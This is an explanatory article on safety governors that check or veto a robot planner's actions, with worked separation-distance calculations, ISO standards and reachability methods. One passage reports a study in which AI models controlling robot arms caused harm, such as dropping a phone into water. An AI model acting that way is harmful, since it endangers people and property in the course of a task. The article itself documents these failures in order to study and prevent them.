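# Safety governors for autonomous robots: checking and vetoing a planner's actions before they reach the motors

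## Where a safety governor sits and what it does

A safety governor is a layer in a robot's control system between the planner, which proposes actions, and the actuators (the motors and brakes that carry them out). The governor checks each proposed action against stated constraints, such as a minimum distance from people, then passes it on, changes it or blocks it. The planner may be a motion-planning program, a conventional controller, a neural network trained on demonstrations or a language model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses of such layers in road vehicles, two-legged robots, robotic arms, aircraft and spacecraft.

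### From sensor to motor

A wheeled robot is on its way to collect a pallet in a warehouse. Laser scanners and cameras measure its surroundings, and wheel encoders measure its motion. Software uses these measurements to estimate the state, which consists of the robot's position, its speed and the objects nearby. The planner uses the state and the task to choose an action, such as a speed and a heading for the next fraction of a second. A tracking controller compares the chosen speed with the actual speed of the wheels and adjusts the motor currents until the two agree. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats.

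Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the same loop for robots that run on learned models, and note that the world keeps moving during the computation, so a well-chosen action can be out of date before it reaches the motors. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that large learned policies often make about 5 to 10 decisions a second, while low-level controllers make 100 to 1,000. The warehouse robot, travelling at 1.2 metres per second, would cover 12 to 24 centimetres between the policy's decisions. Some planners plan less often. In one setting, π0, a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions, executes 16 actions over 0.8 seconds before it plans again, and the warehouse robot would travel almost a metre in that time. A check placed after the planner can run at the controller's faster rate.

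Suppose the robot has slowed for a corner and the planner proposes to speed up to 1.2 metres per second. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) gives stopping distances for a similar robot at that speed. With a quarter of a second between sensing and braking, it rolls 0.30 metres before the brakes act and another 0.45 metres while they slow it. A safety margin of 0.20 metres brings the total to 0.95 metres. In Or's example, an obstructed view leaves only 0.8 metres of clearance that the robot can rely on. If a person is standing still at that distance, at the end of a rack, the proposed speed is dangerous, even if it is a sensible way to reach the pallet.

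The rest of the chain may well let the command through. The tracking controller follows speed commands, and 1.2 metres per second is within its range. A filter on the instruction finds nothing harmful in a request to fetch a pallet. The planner's confidence does not help either, because a model can assign a high probability to an action based on an outdated map. The central formal point in Or is that a high probability under the model does not imply that the action is safe to carry out. The governor compares 0.95 metres with 0.8 and stops the command before it reaches the wheels.

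### The governor as a function

Hobbs and colleagues define the layer as a mapping. Write x for the current state, u for the proposed action and u′ for the action the robot carries out. The governor is then a function G with

u′ = G(x, u).

The governor's first priority is to keep the robot within its constraints. As far as that allows, it must also keep u′ as close as possible to the proposed action u. Engineers usually measure closeness by the size of the difference, ‖u′ − u‖, though Hobbs and colleagues also allow other measures, such as the deviation added up over time. If the proposed action is already safe, the governor passes it through unchanged, which makes the difference zero.

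The order matters because, if a designer merely weighed the two aims against each other, a large enough gain in speed could outweigh a collision. The constraints alone would also make a poor specification, because a robot that never moves satisfies most of them, and some customers might return it (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023, *The Safety Filter*).

A governor must keep the robot able to satisfy its constraints in the future, as well as satisfying them now. A robot that can no longer stop before hitting someone still satisfies a no-contact constraint until the collision. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect governor exists in principle. It overrides only actions that would take the robot out of the states from which it can still stay safe, so it restricts the planner no more than safety requires. For most robots of practical interest, though, nobody can compute this governor, so real ones intervene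 more often than necessary. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares designs by their "filter-inactive set", the states in which the governor leaves the planner's action unchanged. For the same safety guarantee, a governor with a larger set interferes less.

### What can happen to a proposed action

Or distinguishes five decisions: authorize, block, fallback, modify and escalate. In plainer words, and in the aisle, they look like this.

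| Outcome | What reaches the actuators | The robot in the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The proposed action, unchanged | The way is clear and the robot speeds up to 1.2 m/s |
| Refuse | Nothing new, until the planner makes another proposal | The planner has to look for another route |
| Replace | An action prepared in advance | The robot brakes to a halt |
| Correct | The nearest action that keeps the constraints | The robot speeds up to only 1.0 m/s |
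| Hand to a human | Whatever a person approves | The robot waits while an operator looks at the camera picture |

A governor that only refuses actions suits robots that can hold still. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of gates for robot arms controlled by general-purpose AI models. One gate gives each proposed action a safety score between 0 and 1 and blocks the action unless the score exceeds a threshold. The planner then proposes another action. In one simulated task, the gate blocked a route that would have carried a cup of water over a laptop, and the planner found a way round. For a moving vehicle, the governor must also supply a replacement command, because if it only discards the new command, the wheels keep turning at the old speed.

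A governor can replace an unsafe command with all zeros. The software in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) does this whenever a monitored point on the robot lies inside a forbidden zone, which the software widens by 8 centimetres. On a single arm, this sets all seven numbers of the command to zero, including the one for the gripper, even if only the arm's motion was dangerous.

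That bluntness is typical of a strict veto, which accepts or rejects the proposed action as a whole. A correction keeps as much of the action as the constraints permit. At 1.0 metres per second the robot in the aisle needs about 0.76 metres to stop, which fits within the 0.8 available. A correcting governor can therefore let it drive on at that speed for the moment and lower the limit as the gap closes, whereas a veto would stop it. Kim and colleagues compare the two approaches. In their account, "model predictive shielding" either accepts the planner's command or runs a backup, while "backup control barrier functions" calculate the permitted command closest to the planner's.

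A safety filter can replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one only when there is a meaningful way to measure how close two actions are. According to Or, the action, the state and the constraints must also be in a form that the filter can evaluate. Speeds and motor torques meet these conditions. An instruction to put a phone in a bowl of water has no slightly safer version, so a gate that judges such instructions can refuse them but not correct them.

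### The names in use

Engineers have invented this layer several times and still do not agree on what to call it. Hobbs and colleagues use "run time assurance" for all versions of it, and list sandboxing, active safety, emergency braking and conflict resolution among its other names. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "run time assurance" more narrowly, for a monitor that switches from a learned controller to a trusted backup, and reserves "safety filter" for a mechanism that changes a command as little as possible. Hsu and colleagues call both safety filters.

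"Shield" also has more than one meaning. In robotics, shielding means intercepting a proposed action and changing or overriding it (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, 2026). In formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with proving that systems meet their specifications, a shield may be a controller that software generates from rules about the order and timing of events. "Guardrail" is mainly a language-model term, and often refers to a filter on text. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, sorts prompts and answers into categories of harm. Researchers including Or have since applied the term to physical actions.

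*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) distinguishes runtime enforcement, which blocks or edits unsafe actions, from runtime verification, which detects violations after they happen. A governor is a form of runtime enforcement because it acts before the robot moves and can alter the command. Gao and colleagues call this power "intervention authority".

### Reference governors, emergency stops and offline tests

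A reference governor changes the target that a controller receives, whereas a safety governor checks the controller's output. If the target is 1.2 metres per second, a reference governor might lower it to 0.6 and rely on the controller to follow the new target. Hobbs and colleagues leave reference governors out of run time assurance for this reason. The two can be hard to tell apart on a real robot, because a speed command is both the planner's output and the wheel controller's target. The distinction depends on which component the designers do not trust. A safety governor sits downstream of that component, so any faulty output still has to pass the check.

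An emergency stop button depends on somebody noticing the danger and reaching the button. If that takes one second, the warehouse robot has travelled 1.2 metres, which is more than the clearance in the example. The button can also only stop the robot, while a governor can let it continue at a lower speed. But a governor doesn't replace the button, because a person can react to dangers that nobody thought to write down as constraints. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that safety standards for industrial and service robots call for runtime monitoring, an emergency stop and human override.

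Offline testing happens before the robot goes to work, so it has to cover every situation the planner may later meet. This is very hard when the permitted failure rate is low. Commercial aviation defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of one in a billion, which Hobbs and colleagues relate to flight hours. Gao and colleagues give the rule of thumb that after n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If each hour counts as a trial, a tester would need around three billion hours without a failure to reach the aviation figure, and would have to start again after a significant change to the planner.

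A governor only has to check whether the present action is safe in the present state. Engineers must still verify offline that its checks are sound, and Hobbs and colleagues think some confidence in the planner is also necessary. They advise against adding a governor where a simple controller would suffice or where the planner can be verified exhaustively. The extra layer costs money, adds parts that can fail and gives attackers another way in.

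### Origins and the return of interest

The basic pattern dates from the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified baseline that takes over when safety is at risk (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Aircraft protection systems apply the same idea to human pilots. Since 2014, one such system on F-16 fighters has been able to pull the aircraft out of a dive if the pilot does not. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the method's wider use to robots working closer to people, controllers too complex for traditional verification, the wish to update software quickly, and computers fast enough to simulate a recovery while the machine is moving.

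Learned planners have made the need for safety governors more obvious. Zhu and colleagues gave six general-purpose AI models control of robot arms on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. They counted both actual harm and clear potential for it, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Without safety gates, harm rates ranged from 9% of runs for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% for Grok 4.7 on a physical arm. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

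With the gates in place, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11% to zero over 276 runs, while Grok 4.7's on the physical arm fell only to 38%. Four models caused no harm on the physical arm, but with 13 runs each, their true harm rates could still be about 20%. The gates don't account for all of the reduction, because Zhu and colleagues also gave the planner the written safety policy that the gates use, and the planner itself refused about half of the unsafe tasks in simulation.

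The failures were very different. Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and its own wrist camera, and limits on speed and position are a natural defence against such collisions. The phone, however, could have reached the water without touching anything on the way.

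## Turning "keep clear of people" into a rule a machine can check

A governor needs rules that it can test against numbers, and "keep clear of people" contains none. Somebody has to decide which parts of the robot and the person count, how far apart they must stay, and whether that distance should grow with the robot's speed. The wish can then become an inequality such as

d(x) − d_min ≥ 0.

Here x is the state, including the positions of people nearby; d(x) is the shortest distance between any point on the robot and any point on a person; and d_min is the smallest distance the designer accepts. The left side is positive while the robot keeps the rule and negative when the robot breaks it. The constraint set is the set of states in which every rule on the list holds.

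Other rules limit the action directly. For example, a governor can enforce a cap on acceleration by trimming the command. Distance is harder to control because a command changes it only through the motion that follows, so a useful distance rule has to include a prediction of how far the robot and the person will move before the robot can stop.

### Zones, speed limits and force limits

The simplest rule is a fixed keep-clear zone. For a circular zone with centre c and radius r, a robot at position p must satisfy ‖p − c‖ ≥ r. A box needs one inequality for each face. To stay inside the box, the robot must satisfy all of them, but to stay outside, it only has to be beyond one face. A fixed zone works without sensors that detect people, but it keeps the robot out even when nobody is there.

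Many factory cells use a laser scanner to watch a stop field close to the robot and a warning field around it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe cells in which the robot's speed falls along a straight line between the two boundaries. If the stop field ends at d₀ and the warning field at d₁, a person at distance d between them reduces the robot to a fraction

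s(d) = (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀)

of its normal speed. With boundaries at 1 and 2 metres, somebody standing at 1.5 metres halves the speed. More elaborate curves are possible, but the safety assessor who approves the cell can easily follow a straight line.

Every joint also has limits on its angle, speed and acceleration, but these don't directly limit the speed of the gripper. When a shoulder joint turns at one radian per second, a gripper 0.4 metres from the joint moves at 0.4 metres per second. With the arm at full stretch, the gripper is 0.8 metres from the joint and moves at 0.8 metres per second. To enforce a limit on the gripper's speed, a governor must calculate that speed from all the joint angles and speeds. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists one such limit in the current industrial standard, a "reduced speed" of at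 most 250 millimetres per second.

Some applications allow people and robots to touch, and the rules then limit force and pressure. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps part of the body, from transient contact, in which that part can recoil. The standard sets limits for 29 regions of the body. Pressure needs its own limit because the same force does more damage through a sharp edge than through a soft pad.

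A force sensor registers a collision only once it has begun, so a governor that checks actions in advance needs a speed limit instead. A simple model treats the contact as a spring of stiffness k. If μ is the effective mass of the robot and the body part together, setting the energy of motion, ½μv², equal to the energy in the compressed spring, F²/2k, gives

v ≤ F_max/√(μk).

Doubling the effective mass lowers the permitted speed by about 29%.

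### The protective separation distance

Where the robot must not touch anyone while it is moving, the usual method is speed and separation monitoring. The robot may keep its speed only while every person is further away than the protective separation distance, S_p. This is the distance at which it must begin to stop in order to halt before contact:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) defines the terms. In the table, v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the reaction time, T_s is the braking time and a is the robot's deceleration.

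| Term | What it covers | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and brakes | v_h(T_r + T_s) at constant speed |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | v_r T_r |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | v_r²/(2a) if it brakes evenly |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field unnoticed | From the sensor's resolution |
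| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | From the sensor's tolerance |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | From its position measurement |

The robot in the warehouse aisle needed 0.95 metres to stop for a person standing still. If it brakes at a constant rate, reacting and braking take one second in total. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover 1.6 metres in that time, so the required distance rises to 2.55 metres, most of which is the person's movement.

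S_p therefore depends heavily on the choice of v_h. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards around machines, fixes approach speeds of 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8, on the grounds that the workspace is small. With that study's reaction and stopping time of 0.23 seconds, halving the walking speed shortens S_p by 18 centimetres. The formula still holds if people move that slowly, but it cannot establish that they do.

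The reaction time includes every delay from the sensor's measurement to the moment the brakes act. An average is not enough. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* notes that the safety standards require worst-case execution times, which can be hard to establish for a neural network that finds people in camera images.

C depends on what the sensor can detect. For a light curtain, a row of beams that trips when something blocks one, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives C = 8(d − 14), where d is the smallest object, in millimetres, that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with a d of 30 adds 128 millimetres. Z_r hardly matters for a fixed arm, since *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* puts it at about a tenth of a millimetre.

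Stopping distance is less predictable on a walking robot. The humanoid study notes that stopping time depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride, so engineers can only use the worst value they have measured. The robot may also be walking towards the light curtain as the person approaches from the other side, in which case their speeds add.

### Where the rule stands in the standards

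For years this calculation was in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016). In February 2025, ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025). Clause 5.14.5 now covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L covers the separation distance. Hartmann and colleagues stress that Annex L is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. Annex M, which sets out the contact force limits, is informative, although the binding text refers to those limits. ISO's catalogue still lists the old specification as published and "to be revised".

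The new edition does not cover the driving of mobile platforms, or places open to the public. It may cover an arm bolted to a warehouse floor, but it does not cover the warehouse robot driving down the aisle. The latest edition of ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024) partly fills this gap by giving a separation distance for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown. But it applies only to people aged 14 and over, and its approach speeds do not allow for running, jumping or falling. A robot in a shop or a home will meet small children, some of them running, whom the standard does not cover.

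### A worked example: an arm and a person walking towards it

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for a robot arm hung from a ceiling. A person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, and the arm takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. A single margin of 0.25 metres replaces C, Z_d and Z_r.

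Suppose the person is 2.0 metres away and the gripper is moving straight towards them at speed v. How large can v be?

1. Braking takes v/2.5 = 0.4v seconds, so the arm comes to rest after 0.15 + 0.4v seconds.
2. In that time the person walks 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4v) = 0.24 + 0.64v metres.
3. The gripper travels 0.15v metres before it starts to brake and v²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.2v² metres while braking.
4. With the margin, the protective separation distance is 0.2v² + 0.79v + 0.49.

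This must not exceed 2.0 metres, so the highest allowed speed solves 0.2v² + 0.79v − 1.51 = 0. The positive solution is

v = (−0.79 + √(0.79² + 4 × 0.2 × 1.51))/0.4 ≈ 1.41 metres per second.

The same steps for any distance d lead to the speed limit that Parma and colleagues use for comparison with their own method:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT_r − v_h.

The next table shows how the limit divides up the available distance, with rounded figures.

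| Distance to person | Allowed speed | Person walks | Arm moves before braking | Arm moves while braking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.14 m | 0.21 m | 0.40 m | 0.25 m |
| 1.00 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.08 m | 0.06 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.49 m | 0 | 0.24 m | 0 | 0 | 0.25 m |

The allowed speed reaches zero at 0.49 metres, which is the margin plus the distance the person walks during the reaction time. If the planner proposes moving at 1.0 metre per second towards a person 1.0 metre away, the governor must refuse the command or reduce the speed to 0.56 metres per second. The check requires one square root and one comparison, but the governor must repeat it for each relevant pair of points on the robot and the person.

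A straight speed ramp is slightly more cautious than the exact limit and easier to inspect. The exact limit rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight line between two points on the curve lies below it. A ramp that rises from zero at 0.49 metres to 1.41 metres per second at 2.0 metres would allow 0.48 metres per second at 1.0 metre, instead of 0.56.

### What the constant-speed assumption costs

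In the first row of the table, 1.14 of the 2.00 metres allows for steps the person may never take. On the same figures, someone who stays still 1.0 metre away would be safe with the arm moving at 1.60 metres per second, almost three times the limit. But the governor can't predict whether they will stay still.

The governor may also have an estimate of how the person's speed is changing. Suppose the person at 2.0 metres is slowing down at 2 metres per second squared. They will stop after 0.64 metres, so the arm could safely move at about 2.0 metres per second instead of 1.41. Parma and colleagues estimate the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap that will occur while the arm brakes. In their simulations, when the arm's speed limit assumed the person kept a constant speed, the arm ran at only 15% of its planned pace on average.

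The assumption can also fail in the dangerous direction. An arm moving at 1.41 metres per second needs about 0.71 seconds to stop. If the person 2.0 metres away starts running at 3 metres per second, they could cover 2.1 metres in that time and reach the arm while it is still moving. A governor that relies on someone slowing down has the same weakness, because the person may change their mind. Parma and colleagues repeat the prediction 500 times a second and rely on the margin to cover the remaining error.

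In *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, Walter, Bexten and colleagues (2022) point out that a worker's hand can briefly move faster than 2 metres per second, but can go no further than the arm's reach unless the body follows. A system that assumes the whole person is moving as fast as the hand will keep the robot much further away than necessary. To avoid this, Walter and colleagues want cameras that can distinguish limb movement from torso movement.

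Some of the lost time comes from slowing for machines as if they were people, because most sensors cannot distinguish a worker from a driverless cart. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose multiplying S_h by 1 for a person and 0 for a machine, using a thermal camera to tell them apart. In their tests, a camera with a narrow view could pick out a person up to 4 metres away, but with a wider view it could not do so reliably beyond 2 metres. Mistaking a warm cart for a person only slows the robot unnecessarily, but mistaking a person for a cart removes S_h, often the largest term in the formula, when it is needed.

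### Setting zones from records of where operators stand

A stop field has to be large enough for the robot's top speed, but a larger field stops the robot more often for people who are only walking past. A smaller field causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people pass by, which the designers do not know when they install the cell.

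Bajrami and colleagues measured it. They mounted a depth camera in each cell and recorded people's positions on the floor over several production shifts. Software also classified what each person was doing, to separate operators working at the cell from people passing through. The researchers then replayed the recorded movements against each permissible field size and counted the stops it would have caused. Their method recommends the field with the lowest combined cost,

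c_s λ + c_p(1 − v/v_nom),

where λ is the rate of stops, v is the highest speed that the field permits and v_nom is the robot's normal speed. The weights c_s and c_p express stops and slow running as lost production time.

The method was used in two working cells at two companies. In the cell the paper describes in detail, operators stayed mostly in a small area in front of the workpiece, and the proposed safety distance was 1.435 metres, down from 1.744. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Confidentiality agreements kept most of the data out of the paper, and Bajrami and colleagues call the figures indicative. With only two cells, it is hard to know how much of the gain would appear elsewhere.

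A person may still walk into an area the map shows as empty, so the smaller field has to satisfy the separation formula for someone approaching at 1.6 metres per second. With the ceiling-mounted arm's reaction time, braking and margin, for example, the smaller field would lower the top speed from 1.21 to 0.96 metres per second. A cell can still produce more at the lower speed if it stops less often. The records help the engineer choose among safe settings, and a safety engineer reviews the proposal before anyone changes the scanner, so a camera error can lead to a poor recommendation but cannot switch off the protection.

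Even so, Bajrami and colleagues persuaded only two companies to take part. Both were reluctant to change a cell that had already passed its safety review, because any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers conclude that the method would work best at the planning stage, before a configuration has been approved.

### What a list of rules leaves out

ISO 10218-2 acknowledges that nobody can list every significant hazard for every robot application. It contrasts a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. A rule based only on size would treat the tissues as the greater hazard. The separation formula also has a gap. As Walter and colleagues remark, it cannot prevent a person from walking into a robot that has already stopped, and a stopped robot holding a hot bolt is still dangerous. Whether a load is harmful often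 depends on what it is, which a rule about distance does not take into account.

Rules can also conflict, so designers need to decide in advance which ones take priority. Parma and colleagues require their arm to keep its distance from people and to stay within a corridor around its planned path, so that it does not hit fixed equipment while avoiding someone. If a person walks quickly into the corridor, there may be no action within the motors' limits that satisfies both rules. The controller then brakes as hard as it can and, if the arm has left the corridor, temporarily widens the corridor. Relaxing the corridor rule first is reasonable if the corridor protects a table, but less so if another worker is standing just outside it.

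A governor also has to account for whatever the robot is carrying. Suppose the ceiling-mounted arm picks up a rod that sticks out 0.4 metres beyond the gripper, towards a person 1.0 metre from the gripper. A governor that still measures from the gripper will allow 0.56 metres per second. But the tip of the rod is only 0.6 metres from the person, so the limit should be 0.13 metres per second. Walter and colleagues include the tool and attached parts when they calculate the space that a braking robot could sweep through. They also look up the stopping distance for the load, because a heavier load can take longer to stop. A governor can make both corrections only if it has data on what the gripper is holding, including how far it sticks out and how much it weighs.

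## Deciding which states are still safe

The rule for a circular keep-clear zone, ‖p − c‖ ≥ r, tests only the robot's current position, so a robot one metre outside the zone satisfies it at any speed. Suppose that robot is heading straight for the zone at 2.5 metres per second, has no room to swerve, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 2.5²/(2 × 2) ≈ 1.56 metres to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it will cross the boundary half a second later, still moving at 1.5 metres per second. The violation is already certain, but a governor that tested only the current position would not detect it until the robot crossed the boundary.

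To stop within a distance d, the robot's speed v must satisfy v²/(2a) ≤ d, where a is the deceleration. One metre from the zone, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2.0 metres per second. The same condition can be written as a function of the state,

h(d, v) = d − v²/(2a),

which is positive if the robot can stop with room to spare, zero if it can only just stop, and negative if it is too late. At 2.5 metres per second h is −0.56, so the robot would come to rest 0.56 metres inside the zone. If the robot is moving away, it has no need to brake and h is simply d. The formula leaves out the reaction time, to keep the example short.

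The governor judges a proposed action by applying this test to the state the action would lead to. The robot is still safe at 1.9 metres per second and one metre away, with h at about 0.10. If the planner proposes to hold that speed for another tenth of a second, the robot will be 0.81 metres away and h will be −0.09, so the action is unsafe.

### Constraint set, safe set and viability kernel

The constraint set contains every state in which the robot is breaking no rule at that moment. A safe set is a part of the constraint set from which the robot can still avoid ever breaking a rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is in no safe set because it can no longer avoid the wall.

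A set of states is forward invariant if a robot that starts inside it always stays inside it. Whether this holds depends on the robot's controller, so engineers also use a weaker property called control invariance, which requires only that from every state in the set, at least one permitted sequence of actions keeps the robot inside. A safe set is a control-invariant subset of the constraint set.

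A robot usually has many safe sets. For example, the states in which it stands still outside the zone form a safe set, but a governor that enforced this set would never let the robot move. The largest safe set is called the viability kernel. For the braking robot, it consists of all the states outside the zone with h ≥ 0. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) calls the states in the constraint set but outside the kernel "inevitable collision states".

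The kernel depends on the robot as well as its surroundings. Halving the braking strength lowers the highest safe speed at one metre from 2.0 to 1.41 metres per second. A robot with room to swerve might be safe at 2.5 metres per second. A governor cannot prevent a collision once the robot is outside the kernel, but it can reduce the speed of the impact.

### Formulas, grids and simulations

A closed formula such as h takes very little computation to evaluate, but engineers can derive one only for simple motion. The braking robot has two state variables, distance and speed. A wheeled robot on a floor may have five, two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. An arm with seven joints has fourteen, because each joint has an angle and a speed.

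Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it solves, computes the kernel numerically before the robot starts work.

1. Lay a grid over all combinations of the state variables.
2. Give each grid point its present safety margin, such as the distance to the zone.
3. Step backwards in time. Replace each point's value with the smaller of its present margin and the best value the robot can reach one step later.
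4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The value at each point is then the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible. The kernel is the set of points with non-negative values. For the braking robot, the calculation reproduces h. The repetition normally ends because, as *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) notes, the set of unsafe states typically stops growing after some time.

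The method's weakness is the size of the grid. With 50 values per variable, two variables need 2,500 points, six need about 16 billion, and the fourteen variables of a seven-joint arm need about 6 × 10²³. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method, says that applying it directly is intractable in most cases for this reason. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes. Each solution is also valid for only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that discovers its surroundings as it drives would need a new solution after every observation.

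Derajić therefore trains neural networks to approximate the result, for robots with up to 13 state variables. The network learns only how much to subtract from the measured distance, and the amount can't be negative, so it can never label the inside of a detected obstacle as safe. But it can subtract too little and label a state safe when the robot is going too fast to stop, so its output doesn't prove that a state is safe.

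The other approach is to simulate a stopping manoeuvre while the robot is running. The governor predicts the state after the proposed action and simulates braking from there. The action is acceptable if the simulated robot breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe. Computation time grows much more slowly with the number of variables than it does with a grid, because the governor follows only one trajectory. Kim and colleagues simulated a version of this approach called model predictive shielding. It took an average of 1.3 milliseconds per decision for a robot with four state variables and 2.6 for a car with eight, although the car's backup manoeuvre was shorter, at 3 seconds instead of 12.

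### Why a simulation must end somewhere safe

A simulation covers a limited time, but a safe state must remain safe indefinitely. The robot that starts one metre from the zone at 2.5 metres per second is still 16 centimetres outside after braking for 0.4 seconds, but it is moving at 1.7 metres per second and enters the zone a tenth of a second later. A simulation that stopped at 0.4 seconds would show no violation. If the simulation must instead end with the robot at rest outside a fixed zone, the result holds for as long as the robot stays there.

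A robot cannot always stop, and stopping is not always safe. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a fixed-wing aircraft end its manoeuvre in a holding circle and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. A robot that stops in the corridor will be hit, so its manoeuvre has to end in a recess in the wall or at the goal.

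A simulation also proves only that one manoeuvre works. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and whose only backup is to turn left in a circle. If it is driving parallel to a wall on its left, it needs a clearance of two turning radii to complete the circle, although it could avoid the wall from any distance by turning right. A governor that simulates only the left turn will therefore reject many states that are in the kernel.

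The simulation must also be accurate. If it computes a point every tenth of a second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres between points and could clip the corner of a zone undetected. Smaller steps or a slightly larger zone can deal with this. Errors in the model are harder to remove, because they tend to build up as the simulation gets longer.

According to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), designers working on robot arms more often rely on the arm's geometry and braking behaviour than on general-purpose reachability tools. Walter and colleagues, for example, calculate the space that a braking arm could sweep through. They start at the tool and work back to the base, sweeping everything beyond each joint through that joint's worst-case braking angle. The resulting volume covers every combination of braking distances, including those in which the brakes pull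 the arm off its planned path, and is usually larger than the volume for an ideal, controlled stop.

### Every position a person could reach

The governor cannot look up where a person will move. One solution is to treat every position the person could reach before the robot stops as occupied. SARA shield, a governor for robot arms, encloses each body part in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) that expands in all directions at up to 2 metres per second. If the arm needs a quarter of a second to stop, each capsule grows by up to half a metre.

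In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the governor joins one step of the planned motion to a braking manoeuvre at every control step. If the arm's path through both stays clear of every capsule, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it continues along the last trajectory that passed this check, which ends in a stop. The arm starts at rest, so it always has a checked trajectory to fall back on.

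The capsules only need to grow until the arm has stopped, because the governor only has to prevent contact while the robot is moving, which is achievable. If it had to prevent all contact, the viability kernel would be empty in open space, since a person faster than the robot could always catch it.

A drone may have better options than stopping. *HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) compares the positions the drone could reach with those the person could reach at each moment in the near future. The two regions may partly overlap, because the drone can still choose a position outside the person's region. The controller must prevent the person's region from containing all of the drone's, because then no manoeuvre is guaranteed to avoid a collision. This leaves more room than forbidding all overlap, but it is a weaker check of the future, because the drone may have a free position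 at each moment without a continuous path connecting them. The paper describes the later comparisons as look-ahead conditions, not as a certificate.

### Worst-case checks and what they cost

The robot's own behaviour is also uncertain. Its brakes may be weaker than the model predicts, and its measured position and speed may be slightly wrong. Hamilton-Jacobi methods treat this as a game in which the robot chooses the best action and an opponent chooses the worst disturbance within stated limits. A state is safe only if the robot can avoid failure whatever disturbance the opponent chooses. A governor that uses a formula can do something similar by testing the worst state consistent with its measurements.

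The next table applies this to the robot one metre from the zone. The error limits are illustrative, and each row adds to the assumptions in the rows above it.

| What the governor allows for | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| Fixed zone, braking at exactly 2 m/s² | 2.00 m/s |
| Braking may be as weak as 1.5 m/s² | 1.73 m/s |
| The true distance may be 0.1 m shorter | 1.64 m/s |
| The true speed may be 0.1 m/s higher | 1.54 m/s |
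| The zone surrounds a person who may approach at 1.6 m/s | 0.59 m/s |

A robot travelling at 1 metre per second needs 0.25 metres of space under the assumptions in the first row and 1.68 metres under those in the last. In aircraft assembly, a worker follows the robot along a fuselage and finishes the parts it can't reach. Walter and colleagues point out that the further apart the two have to stay, the less work they can do at the same time.

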